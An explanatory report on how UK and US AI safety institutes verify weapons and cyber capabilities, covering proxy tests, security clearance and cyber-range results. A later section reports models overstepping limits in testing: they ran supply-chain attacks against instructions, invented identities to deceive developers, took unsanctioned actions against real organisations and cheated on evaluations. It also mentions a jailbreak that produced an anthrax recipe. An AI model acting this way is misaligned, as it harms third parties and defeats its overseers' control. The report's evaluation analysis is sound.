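# Whether civilian AI safety institutes can verify AI capabilities without defence and intelligence expertise

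## What has to be verified, and which parts of the knowledge are secret

A civilian AI safety institute is a government body, outside the armed forces and the intelligence services, that tests what advanced AI models can do. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed its initials to CAISSI in autumn 2026. This report calls it CAISI throughout. Several other governments have similar bodies, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) identifies these tests, called capability evaluations, as the core of their work. The institutes concentrate on the most capable models, known as frontier models,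 and many of their tests check whether someone could misuse a model to help break into computer networks or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

Many of the people who know how such attacks and weapons work are employees of defence ministries, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies. One of these agencies is the US National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the defence department that intercepts communications and secures government systems. Much of what these people know is secret, so a civilian institute has to get that knowledge from them, work it out independently or reach its conclusions without it.

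A safety institute produces findings for other people to use, so verifying a capability means gathering enough independent evidence that someone who did not run the test can rely on the result. Repeating a developer's figures does not count, even if they are accurate. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised publicly accountable evaluations, free of commercial pressure. The institute would not regulate, take responsibility for release decisions or declare any system "safe". The same paper criticised the fact that most testing of frontier models took place inside the companies that made them, where neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results.

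*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for linking test results to claims, has evaluators state their claim explicitly and decide whether it concerns something they can observe directly or an underlying ability. For example, evaluators can observe that a model answered 70% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. They need several further steps of inference to conclude that the model could help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent, which is a claim about an ability.

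### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation for misuse starts from a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what steps, and which step is hard for them, since a model may excel at a step that no attacker finds difficult. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency to which CAISI belongs, gives detailed public guidance in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines. NIST recommends that evaluators write down the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, and how far a model could help with each task. For chemical and biological weapons, it states that government and law enforcement agencies hold sensitive information on threat actors, past incidents and emerging scenarios, and that a comprehensive assessment needs this information. Its advice on cyber attacks relies much more on public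 material, including catalogues of attackers' techniques, official advisories, the history of costly computer worms, and the grey-market price of undisclosed software flaws as a sign of which skills are scarce.

Evaluators also need tasks, and the most direct test is the harmful act itself. In computing, they can sometimes perform it, as an authorised break-in on a real system. For weapons, they mostly use proxy tests, which substitute public or harmless material for the secret or dangerous task. NIST sorts these substitutes by how they relate to the real task. A safe proxy requires the same skills, as when a person makes a harmless virus with properties like those of a dangerous one. A test of a single hard step is informative mainly when the model fails, because a model that cannot do the step probably cannot do the whole task. Looser substitutes include tasks that experts believe need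 similar skills, and tasks much easier than the real one, where failure would be reassuring. In chemistry and biology, easy tasks had mostly stopped giving that reassurance by January 2025, when NIST noted that the best models often matched human experts on them. Secret knowledge becomes relevant when someone has to confirm that a substitute resembles the real task in the ways that matter, and NIST suggests asking national security experts as well as scientists.

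Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, is the most public part of the knowledge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK, the US and the EU, treats elicitation as a series of experiments. Evaluators vary the instructions and the amount of reasoning the model may do, and they record each change. They tune on one set of questions and report results on another, starting with a split of 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. An evaluator who does this badly gets a low score from a capable model and takes the model for harmless. The effort an attacker could put into elicitation remains secret. NIST tells evaluators to allow for any gap between that effort and their own, but where the attacker is a foreign intelligence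 service, a civilian has little idea how wide the gap is.

Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome against which evaluators check a test result. In a cyber exercise it is often easy to see, since the model either got into the target machine or did not. Instructions for making a weapon are harder to mark. Evaluators will not follow them to see whether they work, so an expert has to judge that using a written marking scheme, and the expert best able to judge may be someone who has worked on the weapon. For nuclear design, the correct answers can themselves be secret.

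The score also needs a threshold. This is usually set in terms of uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the same person without it. An institute can measure uplift by giving volunteers a harmless task, some with the model and others with only their ordinary tools. Deciding how much uplift is too much requires a different kind of judgement, because it depends on how many people are attempting the harmful task and what currently stops them. Governments may also keep the threshold secret deliberately. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark of cyber ability. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts the reason for classifying the benchmark, which is that secrecy prevents adversaries from using it to work out which exploits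 the government can detect.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the standard point that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove it absent. A model that completes a task can do that task, although success on a proxy task does not establish that the model could help with the weapon itself. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have chosen the wrong task or prompted it badly. A lack of secret knowledge therefore does the most damage to findings that a capability is absent. But some of the weakness is unrelated to secrecy. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published with a draft open for comment until March 2026, concedes that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

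### What the agencies hold

The state restricts classified information by law to cleared people who need it for their work. Security clearance is official permission, after vetting, to see such information. It has several levels; in Britain, Developed Vetting (DV) ranks above the Security Check (SC). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends to AI companies that a person's clearance match or exceed the sensitivity of the material. Under the "need to know" principle, however, even a cleared person sees only what the current task requires, so a tester with DV at a civilian institute may still be refused access. American law puts nuclear weapons information in its own category, Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it.

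These rules cover four kinds of knowledge, some of which an outsider could rebuild much more easily than others. The first is weapons design facts, meaning dimensions, materials, recipes and test results. In chemistry and biology, much of the underlying science is in open journals, and a competent civilian team can assemble a good part of it, though not the part about turning an agent into a weapon. In nuclear design, an outsider can do calculations but has no test data to check them against, and in the United States the results might themselves be Restricted Data.

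Operational skill is the ability to carry out a plan under real conditions, with faulty equipment and a defender who reacts. Many civilians have this skill in computer security, where companies sell simulated attacks as a service. Biologists learn hands-on laboratory skills by working with harmless organisms. No civilian career teaches people to assemble a warhead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) holds that most of the critical expertise for AI-related national security crises lies outside government, which supports the case that civilians have the relevant cyber skills and knowledge of AI. But the paper is about emergency response, and the experts it covers range from model evaluators to data forensics specialists, so it says little about who understands weapons.

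Intelligence on adversaries covers what a particular state or group wants, what it has tried and where it got stuck. It comes from intercepted messages, informants and seized material, and an outsider cannot reproduce it, whatever its budget. Published advisories help, but they contain only what an agency chose to release. Intelligence also goes out of date, so a civilian institute will need repeated briefings.

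An institute can get a secure place to test if it has money and permission. It may have to run a company's unreleased model against sensitive questions on computers that neither the company's rivals nor foreign spies can reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing. It estimates that the whole centre, including staff and research, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. A rich state can afford this, but its institute would still lack the intelligence and the design facts to use there.

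### A proxy test with an unknown error rate

How much an institute learns from a proxy test depends on the test's quality. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, meaning they would give real help with some weapon. The institute cannot run the real task, so it uses a proxy test that flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. The test flags 40 models, of which 16 are dangerous and 24 are harmless. Of the 60 that pass, 4 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 7%.

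Now suppose the proxy tests the wrong skill because whoever wrote it did not know at which step real attempts fail. It catches only 8 of the 20 dangerous models, or 40%, and flags the same 24 harmless ones. Of the 68 models it passes, 12 are dangerous. That is about 18%, barely lower than the 20% among all 100 models.

The institute would not notice the problem from seeing 32 flags instead of 40, because it does not know how many of the models are dangerous. If only 4 of the 100 were dangerous and the proxy caught 80% of them, it would also flag 32 models on average (3.2 dangerous and 28.8 harmless), and a model that passed would very probably be harmless.

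| | 20 dangerous, proxy catches 80% | 20 dangerous, proxy catches 40% | 4 dangerous, proxy catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Models passed | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| Dangerous among those passed | 4 (7%) | 12 (18%) | about 1 (1%) |

The institute cannot tell the last two columns apart without ground truth. Better statistics on the same proxy or more questions of the same type will not help. NIST urges evaluators of chemical and biological risk to guard against false negatives, which means wrongly clearing a dangerous model. An institute can do so by flagging models at a lower score, which causes more false alarms, but it will not know how much this improves safety.

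The institute would need only fairly modest help to check its proxy. Someone with access to the real task could establish that ten models are dangerous, and the institute could then count how many of them its proxy flags, perhaps eight or perhaps four. This would give it an error rate without revealing anything about the weapon. Ten is a small sample, and the error rate may change with the next generation of models, so the exercise would need to be repeated.

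### Being right and being believed

An institution is technically competent if it can reach the right verdict, and credible if the people who need the verdict have good reason to accept it. It can be one without the other. An intelligence agency with the real task, the best operators and full intelligence on the adversary may judge a model correctly but persuade nobody outside its own government. A civilian institute with open methods and a good reputation may publish a pass that people believe, even though it rests on the proxy in the middle column.

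The argument over Executive Order 14409 is largely about credibility. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. A second expert team would also make the assessments more competent by finding errors, but the change would do less for readers abroad, who would still have to trust people inside the American system. Hickok expects that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. She opposes the arrangement and offers no survey of governments, but any verdict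 is hard for outsiders to trust when its evidence stays secret.

A civilian institute can let outsiders check its work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the settings, so that others can interpret and reproduce a result. The same guidance limits this by recommending that test questions stay private to stop models from training on them. Outsiders also can't check the work if the institute isn't allowed to publish it. In June 2026, Trump administration officials asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

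How much credibility a verdict needs depends on who has to act on it. A minister with clearance can question the testers in private, but a voter, a foreign regulator, or a company that must delay a product has only the information disclosed to them.

### Two opposed positions

Some hold that only cleared agencies can judge these capabilities, because states keep the most important steps in a weapons programme secret. On this view, civilians who do not know those steps cannot design a good proxy, and they cannot discover that their proxy is bad because the evidence for that is secret too. They also cannot publish everything and invite correction, since a public list of the hard steps would help anyone trying to carry them out. NIST lends this view some support by suggesting that developers consider restricting detailed threat scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm and scenario-specific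 risk estimates to a small group. The UK government started from a related premise, that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require very sensitive knowledge. That premise excludes companies and universities, but leaves open whether the tester must be an intelligence agency or can be a civilian department with the right access.

The opposing view is that only a few parts of the work need secrecy. Elicitation, statistics and scoring use public methods, and the people best at them mostly work outside government. NIST says it may be useful to publish the general framework for threat scenarios, the broad categories of actor and the method for choosing experts. Officials can add the secret parts at the start and the end. Scale AI, a company that makes such tests and has an interest in the answer, describes this division of labour, in which it writes and runs the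 benchmarks while the government supplies subject expertise and interprets the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also finds in UK AISI's own reporting that models already exceed the expertise of their evaluators, a problem that security clearance does not solve.

Scale AI concedes that general benchmarks cannot show whether a model would help an adversary make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and that government has to define the points of failure. The case for the cleared agencies is strongest for nuclear design, where the facts, the skill and the ground truth are all restricted to people with clearances. It is weakest for cyber tests that show directly whether the target machine was compromised, though even there civilians cannot see the adversary's intentions. Chemistry and biology fall in between, and the dispute there depends on the catch rate in the invented example,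 which a civilian institute cannot measure without help from someone with access to the real task.

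## The UK AI Security Institute: vetted staff in a civilian department

Britain deals with this problem by clearing civilians to see secrets and tying them closely to the agencies that hold them. UK AISI sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is well funded for a body of its kind. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By comparison, CAISI expected about $10 million for 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

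The institute's 2023 founding paper started from the premise that only governments can run national security evaluations, but the sensitive knowledge belonged to other parts of the state, and a new office in a science ministry had no automatic right to it. The UK government expected the institute's misuse tests to "draw heavily from relevant expertise inside and outside of government". It listed secure methods of prompting a model with sensitive data, or of fine-tuning it (training it further) on such data, among the tools the institute might build. Such tools might let officials put a secret question to a company's model without the company seeing it. In 2024 the AI Security Institute claimed that state-backed evaluators have a "unique capability" to bring national security information into their tests. Whether they do so depends on whom the institute employs, what those people are allowed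 to see and who will talk to them.

### People and partners

The simplest way for a civilian institute to gain defence and intelligence expertise is to hire people who already have it. The Star reports that the institute's employees come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute's website says its technical staff come from industrial, academic and non-profit laboratories, and mentions national security experience in connection with its policy, operations and strategy teams and its advisory board. This short description doesn't account for every employee, but if it is accurate, the people who design the tests mostly learned their trade outside the agencies, and those with agency backgrounds mostly work in other roles.

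Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025 and held the post for about a year. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the appointment and predicted closer partnerships with the agencies. The UK government's *Adam Beaumont* biography credits him with leading an AI research laboratory and with crisis leadership during terrorist incidents. Such experience does not qualify a director to judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent is sound, but a director who has it knows which office to ask. That office is probably also readier to answer, which matters a good deal under the need-to-know principle.

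Some of that goodwill is personal, however, and directors change. In August 2026 UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a technology founder, would take over as director. He had advised the prime minister on AI in 2023 and 2024 and led the work that set up the institute, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete* biography. His background is in politics and business. Jade Leung also stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 to become vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

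Formal partnerships depend less on one person. Peter Kyle was technology secretary when the institute took its present name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, named three partners:

- the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks
- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's science organisation, whose Porton Down site does research on defence against chemical and biological weapons
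- the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed partnership that studies how AI affects national security.

Dstl is the partner best placed to check the institute's proxy tests, because its scientists know things about real agents that a civilian tester does not. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the two bodies collaborate closely to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning abilities with peaceful and military uses. He did not describe their methods. Dstl might be checking the institute's error rates or only suggesting questions and commenting on drafts. Checking the error rates would be far more useful.

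Secondment, the lending of staff to another body for a limited time, falls between hiring and partnership. UK AISI takes secondees, and in 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to allow transfers of experts. A secondee from a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency arrives with a clearance and current knowledge. A permanent recruit from the same place soon loses both advantages, since intelligence goes out of date and old colleagues share less with someone who has left. But secondees go back, and a scientist whose next promotion depends on Dstl may hesitate to sign a finding that contradicts Dstl's view.

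### Clearance as a filter

The institute can also have its own civilians vetted. Every recruit must pass a criminal record check and the baseline standard for government staff, which covers identity, right to work and employment history. For Security Check (SC) clearance, officials also look at the applicant's credit record and at the files of MI5, the domestic security service. Developed Vetting (DV) adds a long interview about the applicant's private life, a full review of their finances, and conversations with people who know them.

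Different teams need different levels of clearance. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, a job notice from July 2026, asks for SC from an engineer who would help build and protect the computer systems on which researchers run their tests. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, a notice current in November 2026, makes the higher level, DV, a condition of appointment to the chemistry and biology team, and an employee who loses the clearance can lose the job. Applicants do not need to have a clearance already, because the institute will sponsor them.

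Applicants need to have lived in Britain, because vetting officers rely on records and acquaintances they can check. The institute gives inconsistent figures for how long. The residence requirement on its *Careers* page is longer than the one in the chemistry and biology job notice for Developed Vetting (DV), but shorter than the one in the engineering notice for Security Check (SC) clearance.

| Where the institute states the rule | Residence for SC | Residence for DV |
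|---|---|---|
| General careers page | usually 2 years or more | usually 10 years or more |
| Security engineer notice, July 2026 | normally the past 5 years | – |
| Chemistry and biology notice, November 2026 | – | at least 5 of the past 10 years, including 12 months in a row |

The difference between the five-year and ten-year rules affects recruitment. A foreign biologist who came to Britain for a doctorate and stayed for a first research post could meet the five-year rule but would fail the ten-year one. Someone who moves to London straight from an American university meets neither. The institute relies on such people elsewhere. The Star reports that the head of one of its red teams, which attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard. A newcomer with the same background would have to wait years for a post in chemistry and biology.

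Nationality is less of an obstacle. UK AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, though non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules. US rules are stricter, because Executive Order 12968 generally reserves clearances for US citizens and allows others only limited access in special cases. An American institute that required a clearance for every chemistry and biology post would therefore exclude researchers who were not US citizens, however long they had lived in the country.

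Pay further limits who the institute can hire. UK AISI's technical salaries run from £65,000 to £145,000, and some of its recruits turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star. The chemistry and biology team needs people who know the science or the AI, have spent enough years in Britain, and will accept both the salary and inquiries into their private lives.

Clearance also bars an employee from later publishing a secret or anything from which a reader could work it out. Suppose a defence scientist tells a tester that real attempts to make some agent usually fail at one step, and the tester writes fifty questions about that step. Publishing the questions, or explaining why the test contains so many of them, would identify the step. The tester could safely publish the model's score, but readers would have no way to judge whether the test measured the right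 thing.

The rule does allow open work. The institute promises "opportunities to publish" in its adverts for DV posts, and its *Blog* carried two chemistry and biology studies on 26 October 2026, both of which start from public material. One examined whether removing data from the training of openly available protein models works as a safeguard, and the other whether AI agents could rebuild published biological software from limited information. The Star reports that the institute also keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

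### What the cyber tests found

Most of the institute's best-documented results concern cyber attacks. Its testers have measured models' ability to carry them out since 2023, and have repeatedly had to make the tests harder. They began by questioning chatbots and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. In December 2025, the institute reported that models were completing apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from general release, succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks.

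A real intrusion takes many steps in sequence, but a single challenge tests one skill, so the institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model. A month later, the institute tested a later version of the same model. Shah (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete.

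| Range | Results published | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | newer Mythos checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | newer Mythos checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
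| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three solutions to six is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. A model with a constant 45% chance of success would score three or fewer in about a quarter of sets of ten attempts, and six or more in another quarter. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more plausible. It also supports the institute's caution in April, when its testers noted that Mythos Preview had got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range and declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

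The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. Its testers then spent five months on Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used the range. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours.

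The institute described these results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is a fair description of what the models can do, because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all have raised the score. But the score doesn't establish a minimum for their success against real companies. The institute disclosed that Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching it, and that the testers had switched off one of Windows' stronger defences for technical reasons. It also disclosed that a fault in the range's router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could skip the outer machines that the designers had meant them to break into first.

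In September 2026, the institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of a job. Testers gave it a simulated security assignment and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder corrupts software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack on a target outside its assignment, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It still occasionally attacked after the testers rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

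Each completed attack shows that the model could carry out that attack in the simulation. The 29.2% figure measures the model's inclination, so it is less reliable. OpenAI's filters against this activity were off. The model often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The institute regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model that notices it is in a simulation may behave differently.

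Two months earlier, the institute had seen similar behaviour outside a simulation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that during a routine cyber evaluation in July, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, some against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report and then, in October, an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Vetting controls which people can reach dangerous material, but it does not contain a model that has gained access to the internet.

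### Where secret knowledge came in

Very little in these cyber results seems to have required defence or intelligence expertise. The testers could see for themselves whether a model had taken over the network. They set the tasks in ordinary business software, and a private American firm, SpecterOps, helped them build Zero Energy. The results still need some interpretation, since the institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Detecting cheating requires careful reading of the records of what the model did, which is a civilian skill.

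The NCSC advised on the harder ranges while the institute was building them, and helped review Zero Energy's security architecture. A commercial security firm could also have done much of this, though the NCSC may know more about how skilled state attackers get past good defences. The NCSC also explained to the public what the result meant. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, judged that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team. The first judgement requires knowledge of British networks, and an agency that responds to attacks on them has seen more of them than a laboratory has.

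Secret knowledge would matter more for questions the institute did not study. Zero Energy gives no figure for uplift, the help a model would give a human attacker, because the institute did not measure it. Uplift depends on what the attacker can already do. A criminal gang might gain enormously from a model that takes over a company network in 15 hours, while a foreign intelligence service with good tools of its own might gain little. GCHQ presumably has a view on how much such a service would gain, but the institute's civilians could not form one from their own tests.

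UK AISI wrongly expected that no 2026 model would solve its hardest range, even though it had a former GCHQ official as interim director for part of the year, advice from the NCSC and privileged access to unreleased models. Knowing how states attack networks apparently does not help much in predicting the next generation of AI.

Chemistry and biology are harder to assess from outside. The institute reported in December 2025 that some systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge, which can be shown with public questions. But its testers also make claims about weapons. New York Times reporters watched a red team repeatedly prompt a chatbot until it produced a recipe for anthrax. Anyone watching could see that the safeguard had failed, but judging whether the recipe would work requires expertise in the agent. The requirement for DV suggests that the institute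 thinks this team needs access to people with that expertise or to their files. The institute may also require DV because a model's correct answers would themselves be sensitive.

### Access to unreleased models

UK AISI also helps the agencies in return, through its early access to models. The Star reports that it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Because UK AISI works with Britain's national security agencies and shares unpublished research with some of them, it can tell them about a model's abilities before the model goes on sale. Officials elsewhere in government also get direct experience with frontier models. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a project that gave government teams such models for use in cyber defence.

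Zero Energy shows how a civilian result can change an intelligence agency's advice. In a companion post that the NCSC published with the findings, Haigh told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take offline old systems they could not monitor or repair. The agency also recommended treating cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It could make a stronger case for these steps by citing a published test than by citing intelligence its readers could not see.

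Links with the agencies may also help the institute get access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains the company's voluntary agreements partly by allied governments' expertise in national security, as well as in machine learning and measurement. OpenAI has an interest in describing the relationship warmly, but the reasoning is plausible. A company cannot get classified information about who is trying to build a weapon just by hiring people, and a tester with that information can tell it which safeguards to strengthen.

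The institute has no right of access to companies' models, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they train them. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American ones had finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the government had since worked with the White House to keep the institute's access. The institute does not need permission to test openly released models, and in July 2026 it and CAISI jointly tested the cyber abilities of one, Kimi K3. To test the most capable closed models, it needs the consent of American companies and, in practice, the tolerance of the American government.

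### The 2025 renaming and the institute's independence

A civilian institute that depends on security agencies for knowledge may come to share their priorities. Staff who work daily with officials concerned about weapons and hacking could start to regard other harms as less serious, or as somebody else's job. They might also be slow to publish a finding that a partner agency would prefer to keep quiet. GCHQ, for example, collects intelligence partly by hacking computers, so it could have reasons to keep a newly discovered vulnerability secret.

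People who hold this view can point to the government's decision in February 2025 to replace "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports both events. The UK government's press release accompanying the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would have a new team on criminal misuse, working with the interior ministry.

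The government replied that nothing of substance had changed. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. He also pointed out that other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

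The founding paper contradicts part of this reply. In 2023 the government listed societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination and damage to trust in institutions, among four areas for early evaluations. It intended the institute to build on work by bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. By 2025 ministers had explicitly taken bias out of the institute's remit. That narrowed the remit, whether or not the security agencies were involved, and Kyle, in arguing that another team covers the subject, is defending the change more than denying it.

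The institute's publications since then suggest that the narrowing did not go as far as its critics might fear. Its researchers have studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI systems persuade people, and whether models identify themselves as machines when asked. In February 2026 they published a pilot study of AI and productivity at work. They also do a good deal of research on whether humans can keep control of AI systems, a subject in which an intelligence agency has no special expertise.

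There is less evidence on whether the agencies influence the verdicts themselves. UK AISI has been candid about its own failures, disclosing the July incident, the router fault in Zero Energy and the prediction that went wrong. Those disclosures embarrassed the institute but did not harm the agencies. Stronger evidence of independence would be a finding that the institute published even though the NCSC or Dstl wanted to suppress it, but no such dispute has become public.

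## The US testing centre and the National Security Agency

Britain gave vetted civilians access to classified information and left the testing to them. The United States also started with a civilian institute, but in 2026 the Trump administration gave the NSA the main authority over cyber testing and told the institute to stop publishing its results.

President Biden created CAISI through an executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute kept testing models, although people had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. That isn't enough to employ specialists in every kind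 of weapon, so CAISI has to borrow them from other agencies.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the institute set up a formal way to borrow them, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, and took the chair itself. The other members came from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, each member would lend expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they would develop evaluation methods and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The department listed the subjects (nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities) but did not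 assign them to members. Their ordinary work suggests who would supply what:

| Member | Likely contribution |
|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | the chair, test methods, agreements with AI companies |
| NSA | attacking and defending computer networks |
| Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | military uses of AI |
| Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories | nuclear and radiological weapons, large computers |
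| Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | protecting civilian networks, power and water |
| National Institutes of Health | biology and medicine |

In principle, this answers much of the objection that civilians cannot design a good proxy test. A scientist at a weapons laboratory can read the institute's questions and say that they test the wrong step, without having to explain why. The laboratory could also supply the proxy's error rate, which the institute cannot measure on its own.

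A weakness of the arrangement was that an office in the Commerce Department has no authority over the NSA or the weapons laboratories, so each member decides how much to contribute. The announcement also only set out a plan. It does not establish whether any member later compared the institute's questions with the real task, although the Energy Department does run its own nuclear-related AI tests.

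### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI's other asset was its access to models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before and after release. Axios reports that its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms. Although very small, CAISI therefore had access to unreleased models from five of the largest American developers.

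CAISI would test the models in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. There, testers can ask a model questions that contain secrets and check its answers against secret material, without exposing either to people who lack clearance. For chemical, biological and nuclear questions, this could allow tests to use the real facts instead of a proxy. Britain had only listed tools of this kind as something its institute might build.

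CAISI also planned to study versions of models with reduced or removed safeguards. A released model often refuses dangerous requests, so its score reflects its refusals as much as its ability. Anyone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards can use its full ability, so CAISI has to measure that too.

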